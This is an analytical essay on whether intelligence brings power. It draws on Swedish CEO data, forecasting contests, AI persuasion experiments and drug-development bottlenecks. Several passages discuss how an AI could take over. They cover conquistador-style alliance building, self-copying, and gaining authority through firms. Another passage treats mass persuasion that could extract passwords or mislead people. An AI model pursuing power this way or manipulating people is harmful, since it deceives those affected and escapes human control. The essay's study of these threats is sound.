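Earnings are an imperfect measure of power, since a surgeon may earn a lot but command very few people. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) studied chief executives, who do command people. *Are CEOs born leaders?* covers 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 ran companies at some point between 2004 and 2010. At 18, the men took the intelligence test, and psychologists interviewed them to assess "noncognitive ability", which includes emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility. The table describes the men who ran companies with assets above 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion), but the weights come from a model that predicts which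 men become chief executives of companies of any size.

| Trait at age 18 | Share of men whom the median large-company chief executive exceeds | Weight in predicting who becomes a chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Noncognitive ability | 92% | 58% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% | 31% |
| Height | 74% | 12% |
| All three combined | 95% | |

Patel's guess about height is wrong for this group, although height mattered a surprising amount. By these weights, an extra centimetre raised a man's chances about as much as 0.91 of an IQ point. Patel's larger claim fits the data better. Temperament counted for nearly twice as much as intelligence, and more than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. About a third of those men were pursuing careers in management, so a preference for medicine or teaching does not explain why so few became chief executives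 of large companies.

Pay data support the same conclusion. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population. When Adams and colleagues controlled for the three traits, the multiple fell only to 9.7.

Politicians are even closer to what Patel has in mind. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers everyone who ran for municipal or national office in Sweden from 1982 to 2010. Among the men with test scores, mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above the average man in cognitive ability, and members of parliament were 0.84 above. Scores rose at each step from losing candidates to councillors, mayors and members of parliament. Elected politicians outscored their own siblings by 70 percent of the margin by which they outscored the population, so family background explains only a little of their advantage.

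Doctors scored higher than any of the politicians. Academic economists and political scientists came next, and they had some of the lowest scores for leadership. This pattern roughly fits the observation that physicists do not run the world. Still, Swedish politicians are clearly cleverer than the people they govern. Nobody has a sample of test scores from dictators such as Stalin, who had far more power than a Swedish mayor.

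### What a weak correlation can hide

Intelligence could have high returns even though the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. When two traits are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme in one are usually less extreme in the other.

Suppose intelligence and power both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.3. Someone at the threshold of the most powerful 0.1 percent is about 3.1 standard deviations above average in power. Their expected intelligence is 0.3 × 3.1, or about 0.9 standard deviations above average, which is higher than that of 82 percent of people. The median large-company chief executive in Sweden, who earns more than 99.9 percent of the population, is more intelligent than 83 percent. So the Swedish executives are about as intelligent as we would expect from a correlation of 0.3.

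In this example, intelligence still helps a great deal. A person of average intelligence has a 0.06 percent chance of reaching the top 0.1 percent, while someone three standard deviations above average has a 1.1 percent chance, about 18 times higher. But only one person in 740 is that intelligent, and 99 percent of them don't reach the top 0.1 percent. An observer who looked only at the powerful would see few geniuses and could easily miss their advantage.

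Studying only people of similar intelligence hides the advantage further, because differences in luck, charm and ambition then account for more of the variation in power. With half the usual spread in intelligence, the correlation in the example drops from 0.3 to about 0.16. Yet each extra standard deviation of intelligence, on the original scale, still brings the same expected gain in power of 0.3 standard deviations. Returns to intelligence refer to that gain. A correlation also depends on how much other factors vary, so a low correlation is compatible with high returns.

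Studying people who have already succeeded adds another distortion. A board may accept a less clever candidate only if he is unusually good with people. Cleverness and success may then look unrelated among the executives it hires, even if cleverness and social skill helped all of them get the job.

Long-run studies of very able children avoid this last problem, because researchers choose the children before anyone knows how they will turn out. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 high-IQ children, most of them Californian. None won a Nobel Prize, but William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, whom his team had tested as boys and passed over, each won one in physics. The group was far too small for this to show that a high IQ stops mattering past some point, though people often tell the story to make that claim. If one person in a million wins a Nobel Prize in science,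 and Terman's children were a hundred times as likely to win as other people, we would expect 0.15 winners in his group.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, dealt with restricted range by using a harder test. Stanley gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam for university applicants. Wai, Brown and Chabris (2018), in *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education Research*, consider the SAT a reasonably good proxy for general cognitive ability. Nearly all of the top 1 percent of children would have scored close to the maximum on a test meant for their age. The SAT spread out their scores, and those in the top quarter of that 1 percent later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. Terviö mentions a similar pattern in Finland, where about 7 percent of men with the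 highest score on a visual reasoning test became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those who scored below the median.

Data on 48,558 Americans and Britons from four long-run studies also show no plateau. Most outcomes, including those in work, education and health, either improved roughly linearly with ability or were almost unrelated to it. Ability explained between 0.2 and 25.6 percent of the variation in each outcome.

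I would not read these results as evidence about power, though.

Patents and doctorates are rewards for intellectual work, and an inventor can have a dozen patents without having power over anyone. The studies are much stronger evidence for high returns to intelligence in science than in contests for control.

### Groups and nations

In Patel's view, the returns to intelligence go mostly to the group. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks they helped it build a global empire. Patel draws on the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income, while a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the nation does. Patel's explanation is that a person's intelligence also benefits others, because smarter societies save more, cooperate more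 and can coordinate the work of making semiconductors.

The national IQ figures are weak evidence for this. Many come from compilations by the psychologist Richard Lynn, and critics object that the samples for some countries were small or unrepresentative. Wealth also pays for schooling and nutrition, which raise test scores, so prosperity probably causes part of the correlation by raising IQ. Jones warns, in Stanford University Press's *Chapter 1 for Hive Mind*, that his claims describe general tendencies and that almost every case is an exception.

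International school tests such as PISA provide an alternative to Lynn's figures. *Nonlinear Effects of Cognitive Ability on Economic Productivity* compares countries' results on such tests with their scientific achievements, competitiveness and output, and finds that the relationship gets stronger at higher levels of ability. This leaves open how much of the relationship comes from prosperity raising test scores.

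Even with perfect data, a stronger correlation between IQ and income among nations than among individuals would not prove that intelligence spills over, meaning that people benefit from the intelligence of others. If each person's income depended weakly on their own IQ and otherwise on chance, the chance would mostly average out in a country of millions. Average income would then track average IQ closely even without spillovers. Proving spillovers requires showing that an extra point of IQ raises a person's income more when the whole country gains it than when only that person does.

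Patel's example of Trevithick doesn't depend on any of these figures. An inventor can create far more value than he keeps, so it matters whether an AI system resembles one inventor like Trevithick or a whole country of them.

### Small forces and large empires

Small groups have sometimes quickly taken over much larger societies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, collected three cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with around a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean in about seven years.

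Kokotajlo thinks better technology explains part of the conquerors' success but not all of it. He asks what would have happened if Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts the warriors would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He thinks they would have lacked the conquerors' cunning in strategy and diplomacy. The conquerors knew when they could break a promise and how to talk their way out of hopeless positions.

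But he attributes that cunning to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century. Nobody in the argument assumes the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Aztecs. Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence might give an AI the kind of advantage that experience gave the conquistadors. That is plausible, but the conquests don't test it.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that disease explains the American conquests far better than technology or strategy. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his successor, and two of the emperor's surviving sons then fought a civil war over the throne. In Mexico an epidemic struck between Cortés's flight from the capital and his final assault on it. In Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans conquered little until the late nineteenth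 century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. His best evidence is Afonso, who succeeded without the help of disease.

Afonso's case is smaller, however, since he took ports but did not conquer the empires behind them. J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, as described in the New York Journal of Books, attributes Europe's success at sea partly to the indifference of Asia's great land powers. On land, European adventurers depended on local allies and often had to defer to local rulers.

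Historians also dispute how much weapons mattered. Matthew Restall argues that the long steel sword helped the Spaniards more than guns or horses did. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, finds his argument weak where it plays down Spanish weaponry. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, lists five factors that Restall thinks together explain the outcome, starting with disease.

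Allies made up most of the conquering armies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native warriors. In Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*,

 the native peoples appear as combatants in a civil war of their own, one in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. The Tlaxcalans, for instance, had an independent state that the Aztecs had never conquered, and they were old enemies of the Aztecs before they joined Cortés.

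Kokotajlo came to see the allies as central. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes military takeover as a diplomatic process of convincing people to obey you. Each victory brings more allies for the next battle, so a conqueror can start small and never has to be stronger than everyone at once. Like Patel, Kokotajlo thinks power comes from other people's cooperation, but the two differ over how easily a clever newcomer could win that cooperation.

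The conquests show that a newcomer can sometimes gain power quickly, and that his starting resources don't reliably predict how much he will gain. He needs a deeply divided society and people who underestimate him. The Tlaxcalans, for example, surely did not expect the Spaniards to break their treaties and rule them too.

### From people to machines

Narayanan and Kapoor complain that intelligence is ill-defined. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Kokotajlo's group at the AI Futures Project, responds by citing *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), a half-serious paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues. That paper applies the standard arguments against superintelligence to size and concludes that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One of the arguments is that size is hard to define. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person by one measure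 and smaller by another, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than the train. Yet a jumbo jet is obviously larger than a person. Kokotajlo's group thinks intelligence works the same way. Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is a meaningless idea, since a concept that is vague at the margin can still be clear at the extremes. It doesn't address the claim that intelligence isn't power, since Mozart was far more intelligent than a tree shrew and still fell into debt.

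A better reply to Patel is that the Swedish and Finnish data compare people with similar brains, and a machine might differ from all of them by much more than they differ from one another. The data neither rule out nor support large returns beyond the human range. If we extend the earlier example in a straight line, a mind ten standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would have an expected power three standard deviations above average. One person in 740 has that much power, which amounts to millions of people. The calculation is only a rough illustration, because "ten standard deviations" may mean nothing for a machine. Still, anyone who expects such a mind to dominate the world must think either that power rises much faster with intelligence beyond the human range or that the machine has some advantage that no clever person has had.

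Copying might be that advantage. A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of one highly capable AI, all pursuing the same goals. Patel's own argument about groups would then count against his reassurance. A country of Trevithicks is powerful, and an AI that can copy itself amounts to one, with copies that cooperate without being persuaded. But the copies would also share their mistakes, so a thousand might all miss the same flaw in a plan. Banks, courts and voters also wouldn't trust the copies just because the copies trust each other.

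The same reader pointed out that social skill is a mental ability too, and that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people. Among humans, the two abilities overlap only partly. Dal Bó and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between Swedish men's cognitive and leadership scores, and Terviö found one of 0.41 between cognitive and noncognitive scores in Finland. A machine brilliant at coding may therefore be a mediocre politician. But those correlations don't rule out training it in both, and Patel agrees that a digital mind could have a politician's skills.

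Authority is harder to acquire by thinking, because other people have to grant it. A politician as gifted as Trump who lost the election would have no power to command the army. But people do grant authority to those who are useful to them, and a firm that profits from letting an AI set its prices may soon let it choose suppliers and hire staff. The automated firms that Patel expects would acquire authority this way, gradually, through contracts. Intelligence would then bring an AI power mainly by making it useful enough that people give it authority.

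## How much better than humans it is possible to be

An AI can become more useful to the people who might give it authority if there is more headroom, meaning a larger gap between the best human performance and the best possible performance, though its usefulness depends on other things too. Suppose the best human surgeon already saves 99 percent of the patients who could be saved. A perfect surgeon would save only one more in every hundred of them, so extra intelligence would add little. If the best human surgeon saved only 30 percent, a perfect one would save more than three times as many.

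### Chollet's upper bound

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, thinks that intelligence itself has little room to improve. He considers it a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and wrote on social media in March 2026 that people wrongly picture it as something that can grow without limit, like height. He compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder, since further work changes very little once the ball is nearly spherical.

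The ratio comes from his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two learners start with the same knowledge and get the same lessons, the one who gains more skill is more intelligent. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, lists other signs of efficiency, such as adapting to moderate changes without much retraining, applying lessons from one task to another, and using less computing power.

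No learner can get more out of its experience than the experience contains, so some upper bound must exist, but we can't infer from this how close people are to it. Chollet's claim that clever people are already near the bound is a conjecture. He stated his definition in mathematical terms but proved no theorems about it, a point made against him in the dialogue.

He concedes that individual people fall somewhat short of the bound and that machines will have advantages other than intelligence, including faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. He thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

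Machines' advantages in speed and memory matter a great deal for returns to intelligence. Suppose the best scientist learns 80 percent of what a set of data can teach. A perfect mind would learn only 25 percent more from the same data. But a machine that is no more efficient than the scientist, and can study a thousand such sets in the time she needs for one, could learn up to a thousand times as much. Chollet would not call the machine more intelligent, because it learns no more efficiently than she does. Most people who forecast the effects of AI would, because they count speed and memory as part of skill at mental work. Tools only partly close the gap, because a scientist who can store a million papers on a computer still reads them no faster.

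### Uncertainty that no mind can remove

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that there are only a few real-world tasks in which AI can greatly outperform people, as it does in chess. In many other tasks, they think people are already close to the limit because most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that it comes from chance in the events themselves.

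They made two predictions that others could use to judge this view. AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. It also would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

Weather shows how irreducible error can arise even without true randomness. The atmosphere is chaotic, which means small differences in its present state grow into large ones later. Suppose an error in measuring today's temperature doubles every two days. After 20 days, or ten doublings, an error of a hundredth of a degree grows to about 10 degrees, and the forecast is worthless. Thermometers a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only another 20 days. A perfect reasoner using the original thermometers could not extend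 it. It could beat a forecaster with a poor model of the atmosphere, but only within the first 20 days.

Elections and wars may be just as sensitive to small accidents. The AI Futures Project accepts that some forecasting error is unavoidable but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The most skilled person in a village of 100 will usually lose to the most skilled in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. In 1980, someone looking for the limit of forecasting would have pointed to professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", a small group of unusually accurate forecasters, and teams of forecasters with better tools then improved on individuals. Evolution also did not select our ancestors for accurately estimating the probabilities of distant events.

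This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says the current record can't be beaten. It is weaker evidence that much improvement is possible, since athletes also keep breaking sprint records, but by smaller and smaller margins. The AI Futures Project itself thinks forecasting is a well-chosen example and may not have much room for improvement.

### Chess

Chess provides the cleanest measurement of how far human ability can be exceeded, because engines passed the best humans long ago and anyone can weaken an engine by a known amount. The fact that engines win is, by itself, little evidence of how much better than humans it is possible to play, because engines could win nearly every time even if people played at 99 percent of perfection and engines at 99.9 percent.

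In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten uses a more informative measure, the handicap, to estimate how far top chess players are from perfect play. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to give people the advantage again. The best engines can now give up about 2.4 pawns' worth of material. Progress towards the third pawn has been a bit slower than towards the first two, but Alexander thinks it is too early to call this a plateau.

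The size of the handicap a chess engine can overcome depends on the conditions of play. Versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained for handicap games have beaten grandmasters in fast games after giving up a knight, which is worth about three pawns. People make more mistakes when they are short of time, and an engine that starts behind can win only if its opponent makes mistakes. The handicap therefore measures human error under those conditions as well as the engine's skill.

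Nobody knows how large the handicap could get. Alexander asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable, which estimated that perfect play would be three to five pawns better than a grandmaster's and ruled out any engine ever winning without its queen. He admits he knows nothing about chess and couldn't follow the explanation. If the estimate is right, there is substantial room to play better than grandmasters, but a large enough material advantage still beats perfect play.

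Chess also suits machines unusually well. The rules are exact, both players can see the whole board, and an engine can play millions of practice games against itself. A forecaster can't replay an election, and much of the relevant information is hidden.

### AI forecasters against professionals

When Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, professional forecasters were well ahead of AI. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, regularly compares a team of its professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores since 2024. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

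| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94 percent of the time. Human professionals still took the first four individual places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before. Adding more bots made the AI team worse, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

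Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines, with about fifty questions such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 contest and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that by August 20 a bot was leading the summer contest with 661 points to the best human's 621. He works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems held the first two places when the contest ended in September, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and this was the first time an AI had won the cup.

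With only fifty questions, finishing first depends a good deal on luck. For the same reason, Alexander called people and machines evenly matched in July, although people still held the top two places.

Evidence from a third comparison is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from the institute's own benchmark. The superforecasters' forecasts date from 2024, so the two groups did not answer the same questions at the same time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim of parity. The firm employs superforecasters, which gives it an obvious interest in the question. It says it has not found that language models match them in its client work, but admits that the sample is small.

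Good Judgment also objects that an AI relying on market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves, even if traders are overreacting to news. In its example, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts when the Federal Reserve had given no actual signal, and they turned out to be right. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price on some questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. So an AI could get a respectable score on those questions mostly by copying the market.

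So far, Narayanan and Kapoor have been narrowly right that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, since the bots have only tied with human forecasters. But the bots closed almost the whole gap within about a year of the prediction, which few would have expected from hearing only that people were close to the limit. The tie could mean that the bots have reached a ceiling that people had already reached, or that they are passing people on the way to much higher performance. If the scores stay near zero for several more seasons, the first explanation will look more likely.

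### The forecasts that a planner needs

Forecasting contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, while a planner more often has to predict what would happen if it took one action rather than another. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to other kinds of questions.

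Conditional questions are one such kind, for example how a Democratic victory in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expected it to improve gradually.

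Even a good conditional forecast may not identify a cause. Suppose forecasters expect a weaker economy in years when Democrats win. A bad economy under a Republican president might lead people to vote for Democrats and then continue after the election. A planner who took the forecast as causal would then wrongly blame the Democrats. In principle, an AI can separate cause from correlation by forecasting under many combinations of circumstances, such as whether the economy was already weak before the election and whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team to work through but would take an AI only some extra computing.

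Such forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change a single decision and see what follows. The game is much simpler than the world, but it may show how much less accurate an AI is at causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

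Neither people nor AI systems have forecast AI progress well. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. Alexander cites this as an example of how such forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Chance would produce errors in both directions, so repeated errors in the same direction suggest that better reasoning could improve the forecasts.

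### Alexander's estimate of the ceiling

According to The Economist's report on the September contest, published in Croatian by Jutarnji list as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), the key question is whether forecasting has limits that neither people nor AI can cross. Such limits surely exist, but to estimate the returns to intelligence we need to know roughly where they are.

Alexander compared forecasters on a scale where GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, scores 0 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. Giving every yes-or-no question a 50 percent chance scores about −20, and an average person scores about 0. The aggregate forecast of a crowd scores 25, the best specialised AI 30, professional superforecasters 35, and the best human team between 40 and 50. The values are approximate, and he warns that some come from rough calculations that relied increasingly on AI.

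He then made three guesses, which he calls anchors, about how far the best possible AI could exceed the best people. For the first, he assumed that the AI would improve on the best people by as much as prediction markets improve on simple statistical models, which gave a ceiling of 56. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability.

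The second anchor uses Samotsvety, an exceptionally successful forecasting team. If AI could beat Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats the best forecasters of 2010, it would reach 65. For the third anchor, Alexander rounded the chess engines' handicap up to three pawns. He takes three pawns to be about three times the difference between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He then assumed that the best possible forecaster would exceed Samotsvety by three times the difference between Samotsvety and Metaculus's professionals, which put the ceiling at around 85.

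To show what these scores would mean in practice, Alexander imagined a prediction market whose traders are about as good as professional superforecasters, or slightly better. The market gives a 50 percent chance to an event that will happen. He estimated the average probability that an AI at each ceiling would give the event.

| Basis for the guess | Ceiling on the scale | Average probability given to an event that will happen |
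|---|---|---|
| Markets compared with simple models | 56 | 54% |
| Samotsvety compared with earlier superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess engines compared with champions | 85 | 62% |

The second and third anchors depend heavily on Samotsvety's score. The team's published record suggests 50, but Alexander describes that record as partly an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 more realistic. The team is 15 points ahead of the professionals if it scores 50, but only 5 points ahead if it scores 40. The second anchor adds this lead to the team's score, which gives 65 or 45. The third adds three times the lead, which gives 95 or 55, and Alexander's figure for it is about 85. The chess comparison can therefore imply either a lot of room for improvement or rather little, depending on a score that nobody has measured well.

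The chess comparison is also the least convincing of the three. Chance plays almost no part in chess, so all of the gap between a champion and perfect play is avoidable error. But some of the gap between a superforecaster and a score of 100 is chance. Alexander answers that he uses chess only to estimate how close people come to the best possible play, not how easily AI could learn to forecast. However, people could be far from the best possible play in chess and close to the best possible forecasts of elections, so results from one are weak evidence about the other.

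### Reeves's case for a low ceiling

Alexander thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that AI will become far better than the best human forecasters. He was responding to Daniel Reeves, who argues that AI may level off at or slightly above their level.

Reeves's evidence comes from a 2010 study he co-wrote, which compared how well prediction markets and simple statistical models predicted American football games and how much films would earn. Markets combine the knowledge of many motivated people, yet their errors were only about 3 percent smaller than the models' for football and 6 percent smaller for films. The gains may have been so small because the simple models had already captured most of what anyone could predict.

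Alexander replies that the percentages are misleading. One football model used only which team was playing at home. A second also used each team's record of wins and losses, and was 0.8 percentage points more accurate. The market was another 0.4 points more accurate than the second model. Its gain was therefore half as large as the gain from learning how good the two teams were, which doesn't sound trivial. Football leagues also work hard to keep games unpredictable, for example by limiting what teams can pay their players so that no team becomes too strong.

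The 2010 study anticipated this objection and looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing team, which made up 37 percent of the total. In those games, the win-loss model had a typical error of 13.5 points and one leading market had a typical error of 13.0, so the market's advantage stayed small even when the teams were unequal. This is a fair reply, though even the weakest team in a professional league belongs to the same closely regulated competition as the strongest.

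Geopolitical questions do seem to be more predictable than football. Forecasters often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Prediction markets improved on that by 0.04 in the football data, while Metaculus's professionals improve on it by 0.13, which leaves them with a score of about 0.12. Reeves and Alexander disagree about how much of that 0.12 a better forecaster could remove.

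How much better than humans it is possible to be probably varies from question to question. Alexander suggests that a genius who fully understood AI and economics could say almost for certain whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. I doubt it, since the outcome also depends on laws that nobody has written yet and on wars that may or may not happen.

He argues more convincingly that a forecaster can also be valuable for the questions it raises. Before 2020, hardly anyone was asking about a coronavirus pandemic. A better mind might think of such a question when nobody else had, but a contest with a fixed list of questions wouldn't measure that ability.

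### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it would be unethical to try to talk people into ruining themselves. Researchers usually measure changes in opinion instead.

The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025). Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, most of whom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers measured on a 100-point scale how far the conversations moved people's agreement with a statement about the issue.

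The researchers separated the effects of a model's size, its training and its instructions. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model added about 1.6 points of persuasion. Extra training aimed at persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and the choice of instructions by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than a point. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the average shift was about 16 points, and about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

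If size is a rough proxy for intelligence, these results point to low returns, since a model built with a thousand times the computing power would gain only about 5 points. But training had a large effect, which shows that models of a given size had been performing well below their limit, and nobody has found that limit.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The instructions that worked best told the model to focus on facts and evidence, and conversations with more factual claims changed more minds. A well-informed person could use the same arguments, but could not recall and type as many in a few minutes. The models' advantage is speed and memory, which Chollet does not count as intelligence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

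A 16-point change on a questionnaire falls far short of manipulation. The researchers paid people to take part, but most people can close the window if they dislike a conversation with a chatbot. Someone who rates a policy more favourably may still vote the same way. And changing your mind about a tax is not acting against your own interests, especially if the argument was sound.

Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). People took an online quiz and earned more money for correct answers. A persuader, either another person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to steer them towards a right or a wrong answer. Human persuaders could earn a bonus if they succeeded. Claude persuaded more people than the human persuaders did, towards both right and wrong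 answers, and the people it misled earned less.

These people did act against their own interests, but unknowingly, losing a little money because they believed a false answer to a quiz question. Misleading someone in this way is easier than persuading a guard to open a door he knows he should keep shut. The human persuaders were also ordinary participants, whereas the prediction was about trained people. Only a contest against experienced salesmen or fraudsters, with more at stake, could refute it.

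Average effects can also understate the danger. Suppose only one person in 10,000 would hand over a password to a stranger who asked cleverly enough. An AI that talked to a million people would get about 100 passwords, even though its average effect was close to zero. No human fraudster has time for a million conversations, so an AI could gain a great deal from persuasion by trying more often, without being more persuasive than the best people. Being able to talk to so many people would help it much less if it had to persuade one particular official who was careful and well advised.

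### What a modest edge is worth

Chess is the strongest evidence that the best humans can fall far short of the best possible performance at a task. The forecasting results suggest smaller returns to intelligence, because bots have caught up with professionals without clearly passing them. The persuasion experiments suggest that making models larger improves their persuasiveness a little, and that training them better improves it more. None of the three supports the idea that a more intelligent mind can foresee everything or overcome any obstacle by persuasion.

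But a low ceiling on accuracy can coexist with a large advantage in a contest. Take Alexander's lowest ceiling, at which an AI gives a probability of 54 percent, on average, to events that will happen and that the market puts at 50 percent. This sounds like a negligible improvement. Yet the average hides individual forecasts that differ much more from the market's. Suppose the AI gives half of the events on a long list a 64 percent chance and the other half a 36 percent chance, and that events happen as often as it expects. Among the events that happen, 64 percent will be ones that it rated at 64 percent, and the rest will be ones that it rated at 36 percent. Its average probability for them is

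0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.54.

So if it bets at even odds on the events it thinks likely and against the others, it wins 64 percent of its bets. At Alexander's highest ceiling, where the average is 62 percent, the same calculation has it winning about 74 percent. With an edge of that size, it is almost certain to come out ahead over a hundred independent bets.

The same AI would still be wrong about more than a third of the events at the lower ceiling. A government that used it to prepare for wars or epidemics would often prepare for the wrong ones, so the absolute returns could be modest even though the relative returns were high. The AI's advantage also depends on opponents not having a similar AI. Traders who keep losing will stop betting or get one themselves, and market prices will then reflect most of the first AI's information.

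## How physical and social bottlenecks limit what intelligence can do

An AI that could forecast epidemics perfectly would still need laboratories, materials and permission to prevent them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five factors that could hold back even millions of copies of a brilliant AI, but he thinks that, given time, such AIs can find ways around most of them.

| Limiting factor | Example | A possible way round it |
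|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on animals can take months | Learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have too few accelerator measurements to choose between theories | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Each part of human metabolism affects many others | Invent tools, such as gene editing, that change one part precisely |
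| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or run trials where there is less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

In biology, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make the major discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. But he is very sceptical about fitting 100 years of progress into one. Researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment a certain number of times, and each round takes some minimum amount of time.

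Suppose finding a cure takes ten rounds, each with a year of thinking and a year of experiments. An AI that thinks instantly cuts the project from 20 years to 10. To go much faster, it has to cut the number of rounds. If it designs its experiments so well that three rounds are enough, the cure takes three years. To finish in one year, it would have to get everything right in the first round.

Amodei supports his tenfold guess with the history of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Biologists had known of its natural form in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it. Cleverer biologists would probably have realised this sooner. Still, some of those years went on experiments to find out what the odd stretches of bacterial DNA were for, which thinking alone could not have replaced. Amodei also observes that the same few people often make several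 of the big discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Good funding might explain that too, though he adds that many of the successful projects had little money.

### One drug, from design to approval

All five factors have affected the development of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that helps cause the inflammation. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the company Nimbus discovered it using physics simulations and machine learning, and people dispute whether that makes it an AI-discovered drug. The Japanese company Takeda now owns it.

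Physical laws determine which molecules can bind to TYK2. Intelligence helps a great deal at this stage, because a designer can use those laws to calculate which molecules are likely to bind and save chemists from making thousands that won't.

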